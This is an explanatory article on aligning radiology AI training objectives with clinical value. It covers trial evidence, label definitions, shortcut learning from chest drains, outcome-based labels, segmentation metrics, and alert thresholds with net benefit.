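# Designing AI objectives in radiology so that the optimised metric matches clinical value in the workflow

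## How an imaging model's output reaches a patient

Most artificial intelligence (AI) in radiology consists of imaging models, programs that take in an X-ray, CT scan or mammogram and return a score, a mark on the picture or a passage of text. Developers build a model by adjusting its parameters to improve one number, the training objective, which they call a loss if smaller is better and a reward if larger is better. Patients benefit only if a radiologist or hospital acts differently because of the model's output. A model's clinical value is the change in patients' health from using it compared with not using it, net of harms and staff time. With a good objective, improving the number also raises clinical value.

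When a family doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient with a lingering cough, a model can score the image within minutes and, if it looks suspicious, move it up the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist. The report may be ready half a day sooner, but the patient still has to wait for a CT scan, a clinic appointment and the meeting at which specialists agree on a diagnosis, and so may learn of a cancer on about the same date as without the model. This pattern appeared in LungIMPACT, a randomised trial in five English hospital trusts. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* that prioritisation cut the median time to a finished report from 47 to 34.1 hours, but the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference that could easily be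 due to chance. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Nick Woznitza said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial.

### From label to outcome

An imaging model is trained on images that people have labelled using a report, an expert reading, a biopsy or later follow-up. During training, the loss measures how far the model's output is from the label, and the training procedure reduces that distance over many thousands of images. Given a new image, the trained model returns a score, commonly between 0 and 1 or between 0 and 100. The vendor or the hospital sets an alert threshold, and any score above it triggers a notification, a mark on the image or a higher place in the queue. A radiologist reads the image and accepts or dismisses the alert. Accepting it leads to a further test, often a CT scan or a biopsy. The test may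 lead to treatment, which may change the patient's outcome.

Apart from the staff time a model saves or wastes at the reading stage, nearly all its value arises at the end of the process, when its output affects a patient's care. Losses at the earlier steps compound. For example, radiologists working alone might find 80 of 100 patients with cancer, while a model flags 90 of the 100 but only 12 of the 20 that the radiologists would miss. If the radiologists dismiss half of those 12 flags, six patients stand to gain, and fewer still if some of the six wait months for a scan. Persuading radiologists to accept the other six flags would double the benefit without any change to the model.

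Researchers mostly measure how the software performs on its own. *Artificial intelligence in radiology* (Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues, 2025) sorted the published evidence on 173 products certified for sale in Europe into six levels. The lowest two are technical feasibility and the software's stand-alone accuracy. The higher four are its effects on the radiologist's diagnosis, treatment decisions, patients' health and costs to society. Of the 421 papers added in the update to March 2023, 57% measured stand-alone accuracy and about 24% measured anything higher. A third of the products had no peer-reviewed evidence.

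Other reviews found much the same. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a systematic review, covers 21 studies, 18 of them retrospective, and none of the 21 assessed patient outcomes. Nor did any of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, although one enrolled 30,405 people and could have followed them up. Studies of software in routine use consider patient outcomes somewhat more often. *Facilitators and Barriers to Implementing AI in Routine Medical Imaging* found that 31 of 38 such studies reported on efficiency and 13 discussed patient outcomes, a category that included time to diagnosis. Chendeb El Rai, Far and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow*, divide a radiology department's work into nine stages and find research concentrated in image analysis and reporting,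 with much less on scheduling or follow-up.

Regulation gives makers little reason to look beyond time to review. The US rule for software that reorders the queue (FindLaw, *Radiological computer aided triage and notification software*) requires evidence of "triage effectiveness", such as improved time to review, so the chest X-ray model in the opening case would meet that requirement.

### Accuracy in 1,000 patients

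The usual accuracy measures are easiest to follow on a single group of patients. *ESR Essentials*, a European guide to performance metrics (Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues, 2025), uses the example of software that looks for incidental pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung found on a scan done for another reason. The software finds 94% of clots and correctly clears 95% of patients without one. In a hospital where 3% of patients have a clot, 1,000 patients divide as follows, rounded to whole numbers.

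| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 28 | 48 | 76 |
| No alert | 2 | 922 | 924 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the disease, here 30 in 1,000. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients who get an alert (28 of 30), and specificity is the share of healthy patients who don't (922 of 970). Both describe the software and don't change with prevalence, provided the patients are otherwise alike. Positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are true, does change with prevalence. Here it is 28 of 76, or 37%, so a radiologist who checks every alert will find that nearly two in three are false.

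If 500 of the 1,000 patients had the disease, the same software would produce 470 true alerts and 25 false ones, a positive predictive value of 95%. Klontzas and colleagues note that studies submitted for regulatory approval commonly use a prevalence of about 50% to keep sample sizes manageable. In the English trial, only 0.6% of X-rays were followed by a lung cancer diagnosis. At that prevalence, software with these figures would raise about nine false alerts for every true one.

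Overall accuracy, the share of all patients the software classifies correctly, is even more misleading. It is 95% in the table, but a program that never raised an alert would score 97%.

Two further measures require the scores behind the alerts. The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. The table contains 30 times 970, or 29,100, such pairs, and the AUC is the fraction that the model puts in the right order (ties count half). Calibration is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If the model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the patients it gives a 10% risk should have a clot. Calibration can get worse without any change in the AUC. For example, halving every score keeps the patients in the same order, but if the model was well calibrated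 before, every predicted risk is now half what it should be.

Klontzas and colleagues warn that a change in AUC has little direct clinical meaning and cannot show clinical impact. One reason is that AUC covers every possible threshold, including those no hospital would use. It also doesn't account for the harm of a missed clot or a false alarm. Net benefit does this by subtracting false positives per patient, weighted by their relative harm, from true positives per patient.

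### Four uses, four objectives

How an imaging model should be scored depends on how the hospital uses its output. A model that sorts the reading queue should find a large pneumothorax, air around a collapsed lung, because the patient cannot wait. A model that marks findings for the reader adds little by pointing out the pneumothorax, since the reader would see it anyway. A few hours in the queue rarely matter for a faint nodule, but a mark may be the only reason anyone notices it.

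Reordering the worklist is the narrowest use of a model's output. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) *Product Classification* defines triage software as software that identifies time-sensitive images for review and provides no other information from its analysis. Such software can change only the time at which someone looks at an image. Its objective should therefore rank patients by the harm that waiting would do them, and should count the harm to others, because moving one image forward delays the rest.

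Software that marks findings plays a larger part in the reading itself. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a product of this type, which detects and localises suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Its value is the difference between what radiologists find with the marks and without them, but an ordinary loss gives full credit for marking what every reader already sees. The FDA's testing expectations differ according to how a tool is used, with human reader studies for marking tools and time to notification for triage tools, according to a consultancy's summary, Innolitics' *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD*.

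A model can also clear some images by itself and pass the rest to a radiologist, a step known as deferral. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* pools studies of software that separates out normal chest X-rays in this way. On average the software handled 42.3% of images autonomously, with a sensitivity of 97.8%. No radiologist would catch a mistake in that group. If a hospital ran the embolism software like this, the two patients with a clot and no alert would get a normal report. The objective should therefore be to clear as many images as possible while keeping missed disease below a fixed limit. A false alert only leads to a reading that the image would have had anyway. Somebody also has to decide what "normal" means, since an old, healed rib fracture, for example, is abnormal but usually of no consequence. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays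 by artificial intelligence* lists this definition among the key issues for British hospitals.

European breast screening programmes commonly have two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial, one radiologist read the examinations that the AI software scored from 1 to 9 and two read those it scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*). The ideal score for this purpose would identify the women for whom a second reader makes a difference. These are not necessarily the women at highest risk, because some cancers are obvious to the first reader. The trial also used the software as decision support during the reading (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*), so a single score had to serve both purposes.

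The newest use is drafting the report. In June, Reuter (2026) reported in *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* that the FDA had given its breakthrough designation, which speeds review but does not permit sale, to Aidoc's software for drafting chest X-ray reports on more than 100 findings. A company release, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), announced another designation in November. The drafts can be close to human standard. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* describes a large study in which raters accepted 70.5% of AI-written chest X-ray reports and 73.3% of radiologists' own, though the figures come from repeated ratings of the same cases. The objective for a draft has to cover everything the report asserts or leaves out, weighted by what a doctor would do about it,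 and the time a radiologist spends on corrections. Resemblance to a human report is a poor substitute because a one-word difference can reverse a finding, as with "no pneumothorax" and "pneumothorax".

### Proxies and how they fail

Developers cannot train a model on clinical value itself, because the outcomes arrive too late and depend on too many other factors. Even a trial may have to wait years for data on interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next screening round. Developers instead optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for clinical value, such as agreement with labels, AUC or turnaround time (the time from taking an image to finishing its report).

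Governments can also fund AI on the basis of a proxy. In June 2026 the British government committed £20 million to bringing chest X-ray AI to every English hospital trust by 2029. The announcement, the Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026), justifies the programme largely by the time radiologists take to analyse scans, which it gives as an average of four days, against eight "for the most complex cases previously". The two figures may not cover the same kind of case. Eleven weeks earlier, the LungIMPACT trial had shown that reporting can get faster without diagnosis getting faster. However, the trial does not settle whether the wider programme will work, because radiologists in both groups could see the AI's marks and only the order of the queue differed.

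A model with an impressive score can disappoint for three reasons. First, the metric may omit something that matters. If the metric is the number of cancers found, a lethal tumour counts the same as one that would never have harmed the patient. Finding harmless tumours, called overdiagnosis, exposes people to unnecessary treatment. More data of the same sort will not help, because the model is already doing what the metric rewards.

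Poor generalisation is a different fault, in which the target is right but the model fails on new data. *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* covers a commercial tool that its makers trained on 262,445 adult chest X-rays and researchers then tested on children. The tool checks for ten findings, including a widened mediastinum (the space between the lungs). In a healthy infant, the thymus gland fills much of that space and can make it look wide, which a model cannot learn from adult X-rays. The remedy is to test the model on local patients and retrain it if necessary.

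Poor uptake means that a correct output leads to no action, either because the radiologist dismisses the alert or because the hospital has no scanner slot. *What is Implementation Science* (Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues, 2026) separates implementation outcomes, such as whether staff adopt a tool and use it as its designers intended, from clinical outcomes, which are the effects on the patient. Improving uptake may not require any change to the model. In an earlier British study that Woznitza and colleagues cite, radiographers reported chest X-rays immediately and sent patients straight to a same-day CT scan, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. That study included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

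A hospital can usually tell these faults apart by checking the chain in order. If sensitivity and specificity drop on the hospital's own recent scans, the model generalises poorly. If they stay the same but reports and scan bookings don't change, the problem is uptake. If bookings change but patients do no better, the target is probably at fault. The opening case is mainly a problem of uptake, though anyone who bought the software to shorten turnaround time also chose the wrong target.

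In the opinion paper *Rethinking AI in Medical Imaging*, Rahmim, Bayasi and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has "optimized for benchmark performance rather than clinical utility", and they attribute eight failings to this. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which developers compare models. Some of the eight failings seem to be different problems. A shortage of shared data mostly hurts generalisation, and software that does not connect to hospital systems limits uptake. The publication counts are consistent with the paper's claim but do not prove it, because a benefit may exist even if nobody measured it.

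There is also evidence against the charge. Rahmim and colleagues grant that stroke triage tools and breast screening algorithms already show meaningful clinical value. In the MASAI trial, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. There were also 12% fewer interval cancers, though that difference was not statistically significant. The charge is best treated as a prediction that models whose objectives are closer to clinical use will do more for patients than models with better benchmark scores. If uptake is the real constraint, changing the objective will make little difference until hospitals change what they do with the output.

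## What the training label counts as disease

A label is the answer attached to a training image, and a developer obtains it by applying a rule to a record. For example, the rule might label an image positive if an old report mentions a pneumothorax without ruling it out. The training loss measures only how far the model's output is from the label, so a model can fit its labels almost perfectly and still be useless if the rule counts the wrong patients as diseased.

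Let d be 1 if the patient has the disease and y be 1 if the label is positive. Under the usual losses, the best possible score for an image x is P(y = 1 | x), the share of images looking like x that carry a positive label, but a doctor wants the probability of disease, P(d = 1 | x). Suppose the labels never mark a healthy patient as diseased but miss 40% of diseased patients at random. The best possible model then gives an unmistakable case a score of 0.6 instead of 1. It still ranks patients correctly, and rescaling the scores corrects the calibration. If the missed 40% are mostly small or early cases, however, the model learns to give such cases low scores, which also makes the ranking wrong in a way that rescaling cannot correct.

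### Where labels come from

Report text is the easiest source of labels to obtain, because hospitals already have millions of reports and software can search them. But the rules for converting reports into labels can produce labels that differ greatly from what the image shows. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) gives rules for labelling chest tubes from reports. A tube counts as incorrectly placed if the report mentions a pneumothorax of at least moderate size on the same side, whether or not it describes where the tube lies.

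When a report doesn't mention a finding, the label is harder to interpret, because radiologists leave out a good deal. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, followed a common procedure and treated every finding that a report left out or called uncertain as absent. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, compared the routine "abnormal" label on a set of limb X-rays with a radiologist's later review. The label was "abnormal" for 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues consider this omission mostly harmless, since degenerative joint disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding. Labels from routine practice therefore reflect partly what the radiologist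 saw and partly what seemed worth mentioning, which can even bring them closer to clinical value.

When experts re-read the images, the labels don't depend on interpreting a report's wording. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) therefore repeats its main result on SIIM-ACR, a collection in which a radiologist outlined each pneumothorax. But re-reading is expensive, and SIIM-ACR has about 10,700 X-rays, while ChestX-ray14, a public collection labelled from reports, has 112,120. Experts also can't label what the image doesn't show, and they record only the categories on their list. A hip fracture model that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined had an AUC of 0.994 and found 98.1% of fractures, but it found 90.0% of the subtle ones, which a tired doctor is most likely to miss. This gap became visible only after a radiologist had sorted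 the fractures by type.

A biopsy determines whether tissue is cancerous, but doctors biopsy only patients they already suspect of having cancer. If 40 of 1,000 patients have cancer, and radiologists send 50 for biopsy and find 30 of the cancers, the other ten either enter the training set labelled as healthy or are left out. A model trained only on the 50 biopsied patients learns to tell malignant from benign among suspicious images, but has no ordinary images to learn from. A positive biopsy also doesn't rule out overdiagnosis, because the cancer might never have harmed the patient. The label can also come from a more sensitive scan, such as a CT for a chest X-ray, but some nodules on the CT will be invisible on the X-ray. A model can reduce its loss on those cases only by guessing from other features of the image.

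Later events and symptoms, such as death, surgery or pain, are the labels closest to what patients care about. But they don't show which part of the image matters, and some of their causes don't appear in any image.

### Treated patients in the pneumothorax label

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray, but the edge of a partly collapsed lung can be a faint line. A pneumothorax can kill if untreated but is usually benign once treated, so a model that detects it is most valuable in patients who don't yet have a drain.

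Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a network trained on ChestX-ray14. While reviewing its errors, a radiologist noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax case in the test set for a drain, and 80% had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Its positive predictive value was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without. The paper's term for such unrecognised subgroups within a label is hidden stratification.

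Most of these labels were correct, since the patients with drains did have a pneumothorax. More careful reading would not have helped, as a repeat of the test on SIIM-ACR shows. In *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) evaluated eight foundation models, which are large networks pre-trained on many images and then adapted to a task, and SegFormer, a network trained from scratch. Chest tubes appeared in 74% of the X-rays with a pneumothorax and 11% of those without. The researchers then looked only at the smallest quarter of pneumothoraces, where a shortcut would matter most. The table gives results for SegFormer and four of the foundation models after full training on the task.

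| Model | AUC, all images | Sensitivity, small, with tube | Sensitivity, small, no tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ark+ | 0.965 | 92% | 59% |
| MedImageInsights | 0.959 | 96% | 72% |
| CheXagent | 0.958 | 93% | 45% |
| RAD-DINO | 0.924 | 94% | 38% |
| SegFormer | 0.887 | 91% | 46% |

Anyone choosing a model by AUC would pick Ark+, which misses two in five of the small untreated cases. When the researchers trained only a final layer on top of MedImageInsights, its sensitivity was 97% for cases with a tube and 50% for cases without one. Adapting the whole network raised sensitivity without a tube to 72%, so training can weaken the shortcut.

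The mix of patients determines how well such a model appears to work. In the small-pneumothorax group, 77% of patients had tubes, so SegFormer's sensitivity for the whole group comes to about 81%. In an emergency department where nobody has a tube yet, the same model would find fewer than half of small pneumothoraces. These estimates are rough because only 138 small cases had no tube.

A gap in sensitivity doesn't prove that the models rely on the drain, since patients with drains may differ in other ways. Patients who have a drain but no pneumothorax provide better evidence. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) found that the model MedCLIP gave these patients higher pneumothorax scores than patients with neither, although both groups scored low. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) found that five of six models trained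 on pairs of images and reports did better on pneumothorax in patients with drains than in those without. The exception, CXR-CLIP, had an AUC of 0.45 for pneumothorax on another dataset, so it had little diagnostic ability for a shortcut to exaggerate.

Drains can also produce what looks like sex bias. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers balanced the two sexes for drains.

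The drain is the most visible trace of a patient's history, but not the only one. Wang and colleagues predicted labels from the notes of earlier hospital stays alone and reached an AUC of 0.712 for pneumothorax. They then paired each positive X-ray with a negative one from a patient whose notes implied nearly the same risk. On these pairs, the image model's AUC for pneumothorax fell from 0.879 to 0.722. The model may have been using signs of the patient's history in the image. Alternatively, as Wang and colleagues point out, X-rays of high-risk patients without a pneumothorax may be harder to read.

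Finding a hidden subgroup takes work because hospital databases rarely record it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried grouping images automatically by the network's internal features. Drains appeared in 17% of the pneumothorax cases in the high-error group and 84% of those in the low-error group, but the same method failed on the limb X-rays. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) argues more generally that, because training encourages networks to discard irrelevant variation, their internal features may not separate the images that cause errors. A developer who already suspects that drains are a problem can train a second model to find them. The detector in *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) found every drain in its test set, with an overall accuracy of 97.1%.

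Once the drains are marked, the developer can redefine the label. For a model meant to raise alerts, the positive class should be untreated pneumothorax. Moving all X-rays with drains into the negative class would teach the model to treat a drain as a sign that there is no pneumothorax, and it might ignore a patient whose drain had failed. It is safer to train and report on X-rays with and without drains separately.

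### Patients' pain in place of radiologists' grades

A developer can also replace the label altogether. A 2021 study by Pierson and colleagues, which Grote and Keeling (2022) examine in *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, did this for osteoarthritis of the knee. Radiologists grade the disease from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which dates from the 1950s and is based on white British patients. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The extra pain comes either from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or from something inside it that the grade does not measure.

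The researchers used X-rays from 4,172 people who had osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it. Each person rated the pain in each knee on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100, with lower scores for worse pain. A network learned to predict that score from the X-ray, using 25,049 observations from 2,877 people, and the researchers tested it on the other 1,295. Grades did not disappear from the training. The loss was

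(pain − predicted pain)² + λ × Σ (feature − predicted feature)²,

where the sum runs over 19 features that radiologists had scored, including the grade, and λ sets their weight. The features steered the network towards medically meaningful parts of the image, but the researchers selected the final models by how well they predicted pain.

Black patients' scores were on average 10.6 points worse than other patients'. The gap was 9.7 points among patients with equal grades and 6.1 points among patients with equal network predictions, so the grade accounted for 9% of it and the network for 43%. For the gap by income, the grade accounted for 16% and the network for 32%. When the researchers trained a network of the same design to predict the grade instead, it closely reproduced the radiologists' grades (R² = 0.87). That would usually count as a success, but this network would have missed whatever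 the grade misses.

The racial mix of the training data also mattered. Networks trained on mixed samples explained, on average, 4.9 times as much of the racial gap as the grade did, compared with 2.3 times for a network trained on an equally large sample without any Black patients.

Despite the 43% result, the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between individuals, compared with 10% for the grade, so most of the variation remained unpredictable from the X-ray. The researchers could not determine which features of the knee the network used. They also simulated a rule that offers surgery to people with severe pain and a severe X-ray. Replacing the grade with the network's score raised the share of Black patients' knees that qualified from 11% to 22%. Nobody received an operation on this basis, so it is unknown whether those patients would have benefited.

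Grote and Keeling object that the study assumes a cause inside the knee without giving a causal explanation, when stress or physically demanding work could also be responsible. X-rays can reveal more than the state of a joint. Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained networks on the same collection of knee X-rays to predict whether people avoided refried beans or beer, and reached AUCs of 0.63 and 0.73. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, also warn that networks predicting patients' outcomes from X-rays may use a shortcut. For example, if a clinical centre's X-rays have a recognisable look and its patients report more pain, a network could predict pain by recognising the centre.

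Pierson and colleagues had checked for this by training on four of the five centres and testing on the fifth, whose typical pain level the network couldn't have memorised. On average, its predictions still accounted for 31% of the racial gap, against 7% for the grade. They also remained informative after adjustment for weight, age, race and income. Recognising the centre therefore can't explain the whole result, but it may explain part of it, since the share fell from 43% to 31%. The objection about work is harder to dismiss, but it may not contradict the finding, because years of kneeling on building sites can damage a knee in ways an X-ray shows. The choice of treatment depends on whether repairing the knee would relieve the pain, which can only be established by a study that treats patients according to the score.

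### When outcome labels do worse

The knee study had unusually favourable conditions for training on outcomes, so it doesn't show that developers should always do so. People reported their pain at around the time of the X-ray, which meant there was no wait for the outcome. They belonged to a research cohort with scheduled visits, and 87% of them had complete enough data to be included. The label was also a symptom, which doesn't depend on a doctor's decision to operate.

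Routine records are much less complete. Alkhatatbeh, Alkhatatbeh and colleagues (2026), in *Racial disparities in pain and total knee arthroplasty across knee osteoarthritis phenotypes*, studied 33,553 patients with knee osteoarthritis at a large American health system. Of these, 13,523 (40%) had no knee pain score recorded within 90 days of the X-ray. Leaving such patients out of the training data is safe only if their pain was much like that of similar patients with a score. If staff record pain mostly when patients complain of it, a model trained on the recorded scores will predict too much pain for the other patients.

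Operations are easier to find in the records than pain scores, and *Forecasting knee arthroplasty surgery with deep learning* describes a model trained to predict knee replacement. But patients and surgeons decide whether to operate, and access to surgery influences that decision. Alkhatatbeh and colleagues sorted patients into three groups by their X-rays, pain and other illnesses. In the group with the most advanced joint damage, typical pain was 4 out of 10 and 85% had a knee replacement at some point. In a group with severe pain but somewhat less damage, typical pain was 8 out of 10 and 55% had one. Black patients made up 29% of the first group and 54% of the second. The second group later had surgery at a lower rate even after adjustment for joint damage, pain, age, sex and race. A model trained on these operations would give lower scores to many of the patients in the most pain. If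 surgeons then used the scores to choose patients for surgery, the model would help perpetuate the lower rate of surgery among these patients.

Successful treatment can distort a label even more. Suppose 100 patients have a pneumothorax. Doctors spot and drain the 90 obvious cases, and two of those patients deteriorate. They miss the ten subtle cases, and five of those patients deteriorate. If the label is "deteriorated within a day", the risk is about 2% for obvious cases and 50% for subtle ones. A model that fits these labels perfectly will rank an obvious pneumothorax as nearly harmless because doctors have always treated it. If a hospital sorted its queue by this score, the obvious cases would move to the back and their treatment would come too late. The score should reflect the risk without prompt treatment, but the records contain almost no untreated patients with an obvious pneumothorax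 from which to estimate it.

If an outcome used as a label takes five years to appear, the training images are at least five years old, and scanners, patients and treatments may have changed since. An expert's reading of the image is available the same week and does not depend on what doctors did next. It is the better label for a finding that always calls for action, such as an untreated pneumothorax. An outcome is worth using when the expert's category is itself in doubt, as with the knee grade. Even then, a developer can train on both, as Pierson and colleagues did.

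### Pixels, lesions and patients

A label also has a unit, which may be the pixel (or voxel, its equivalent in a three-dimensional scan), the lesion (a single area of disease), or the whole patient. The same output can look excellent when measured by one unit and poor when measured by another.

Developers usually score outlines with the Dice coefficient, which compares the model's outline, or mask, with the expert's:

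Dice = 2 × shared voxels / (voxels in the model's mask + voxels in the expert's mask).

The Dice coefficient runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. In a patient with a tumour of 50,000 voxels and a metastasis (a secondary tumour) of 50 voxels, a model that outlines the tumour perfectly but misses the metastasis has a Dice of 2 × 50,000 / (50,000 + 50,050), or 0.9995. A second model that finds the whole metastasis but leaves out 1% of the large tumour at its edge has a Dice of 0.995. The first model scores higher, although missing the metastasis could change the patient's treatment and missing the edge probably would not. The first model found only one of the two lesions, but it would still be correct if results were counted by patient, because it identified somebody with cancer.

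Klontzas and colleagues warn that overlap measures favour large, rounded objects and recommend also reporting a surface distance, which measures how much of the two boundaries lies close together. That helps with thin or irregular shapes but barely penalises missing the metastasis. The metastasis has a thousandth of the large tumour's volume and, if the two have the same shape, a hundredth of its surface area, so a model that missed only the metastasis would still get a surface-based score of about 0.995.

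Counting lesions deals with the problem directly. The evaluator decides how much overlap makes a hit, then plots the share of lesions found against the average number of false marks per image. This graph is called the free-response operating characteristic (FROC) curve. Klontzas and colleagues measure overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, and give 0.1 and 0.5 as typical thresholds. Two equal boxes that share half their area score one third, so the mark counts as a hit at the 0.1 threshold but not at 0.5.

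A training loss can count lesions too. One way is to compute Dice separately in the neighbourhood of each of the K true lesions and minimise

1 − (Dice₁ + … + Dice_K) / K.

In the example, finding the metastasis lowers an ordinary Dice loss by 0.0005 and this loss by 0.5. But a false mark far from any true lesion doesn't enter the average, so the loss needs a separate penalty for it. In a tiny lesion, an error of a few voxels now changes the loss a lot, even though it may only reflect a difference between two experts' outlines. The developer also needs labels that separate one lesion from the next. Weighting every lesion equally is still a proxy for clinical value, since some small lesions are harmless.

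The choice of unit also affects shortcuts. Li and colleagues also trained their models to outline each pneumothorax, a task in which marking the drain does not raise the score. For small pneumothoraces, SegFormer's Dice was 0.25 with a drain and 0.31 without, so the drain no longer gave an advantage. However, both scores are low, and this part of the study used only X-rays with a pneumothorax, so it did not test whether the models could detect one.

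In *Metrics Reloaded*, Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues (2022) set out a procedure for choosing among such measures, which a large international group of experts agreed on through structured rounds of consultation. The user first describes the task in a "problem fingerprint", which records what matters clinically (a structure's boundary, volume or centre), how small the structures are, how unbalanced the data are and whether an image may contain no target. The user then uses the fingerprint to identify the problem category and, from that, suitable measures. One common error they list is treating lesion detection as an outlining task, as in the metastasis example. A measure for radiotherapy planning may need to give most weight to the boundary, while one for deciding whether a cancer has spread needs to account for each lesion.

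They also warn against pooling results without accounting for which patient or hospital each result came from. Suppose ten patients have 50 metastases between them, 41 in one patient and one in each of the others. A model that finds those 41 and misses the other nine has a sensitivity of 82% by lesion and 10% by patient. The nine patients it misses each have a single metastasis, so they are the most likely to be candidates for surgery or targeted radiotherapy.

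## Error costs, alert thresholds and the training loss

Even a model trained on good labels needs a well-chosen alert threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more disease but raises more false alerts, so the right setting depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a false alert. Developers can account for these harms after training, when they choose the threshold, or during training, by building them into the loss. In tests so far, building them into the loss has rarely helped.

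### From error costs to a threshold

Suppose a patient has a probability p of having a blood clot in the lung. Let B be the gain from a true alert, meaning how much better off a patient with a clot is with the alert than without it. Let C be the cost of a false alert, which includes any harm to a patient without a clot and the staff time it takes up. The expected gain from an alert is pB and the expected cost is (1 − p)C, so the alert is worthwhile if

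pB > (1 − p)C, or equivalently p/(1 − p) > C/B.

The alert threshold t is the risk at which gain and cost are equal:

t/(1 − t) = C/B.

If a false alert does a ninth as much harm as a true alert does good, t is 10%. If the harm and good are equal, t is 50%. Much software uses 50% by default, which is appropriate only if a missed clot is no worse than a false alert.

*Decision-Making under Miscalibration* (Rothblum and Yona, 2022) gives a numerical example for colorectal cancer. A missed cancer scores −100, a cancer found early −11, an unnecessary examination −1 (for the risk of bleeding or a perforated bowel) and a healthy person left alone 0. A true alert therefore gains −11 − (−100), or 89, and a false one loses 1. The alert threshold is a cancer probability of 1/(89 + 1), or about 1.1%.

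Doctors often disagree about which threshold to use. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common recommendation is advanced surgery above a risk of 10%, but clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a 5% threshold accepts 19 unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one, compared with 1.5 at a 40% threshold.

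Some developers avoid the question by choosing the threshold with the highest Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Both Van Calster and colleagues and Klontzas and colleagues advise against this because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important. For a well-calibrated model, this threshold also equals the prevalence. If 3% of patients have a clot, t is 3%, which implies that the harm of a false alert is 1/32 of the benefit of a true one. If prevalence doubled, the implied harm would roughly double too, even though nothing had changed for any individual patient.

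### Net benefit and AUC

Once the hospital has settled the cost ratio C/B, it can calculate a model's net benefit:

net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t),

where TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alerts and N the number of patients. As Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, a net benefit that is higher by 0.01 is worth as much as one more true alert per 100 patients with no extra false ones. Never raising an alert has a net benefit of zero. Raising one for every patient has a net benefit of π − (1 − π) × t/(1 − t), where π is the prevalence. A model is worth using only if it beats both. A graph of net benefit against t, called a decision curve, shows for which thresholds it does.

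The AUC averages a model's sensitivity over every false-alert rate, from 0 to 100% of healthy patients, and ignores error costs. It can therefore rank two models wrongly for a particular use. The table compares two invented models on 1,000 scans, 30 of them with a clot. Each model can be set to flag either 5% or 20% of healthy patients.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts, with about 49 false ones | 18 | 24 |
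| True alerts, with 194 false ones | 29 | 25 |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Best net benefit per 1,000 scans if C/B is 1/10 | 13 | 19 |
| Best net benefit per 1,000 scans if C/B is 1/50 | 25 | 23 |

Model A has the higher AUC, but only because it does better at settings that produce more than 194 false alerts. If a hospital judges that a false alert does a tenth as much harm as a true alert does good, model B is better by the equivalent of six clots per 1,000 scans. Model A is better if false alerts do very little harm.

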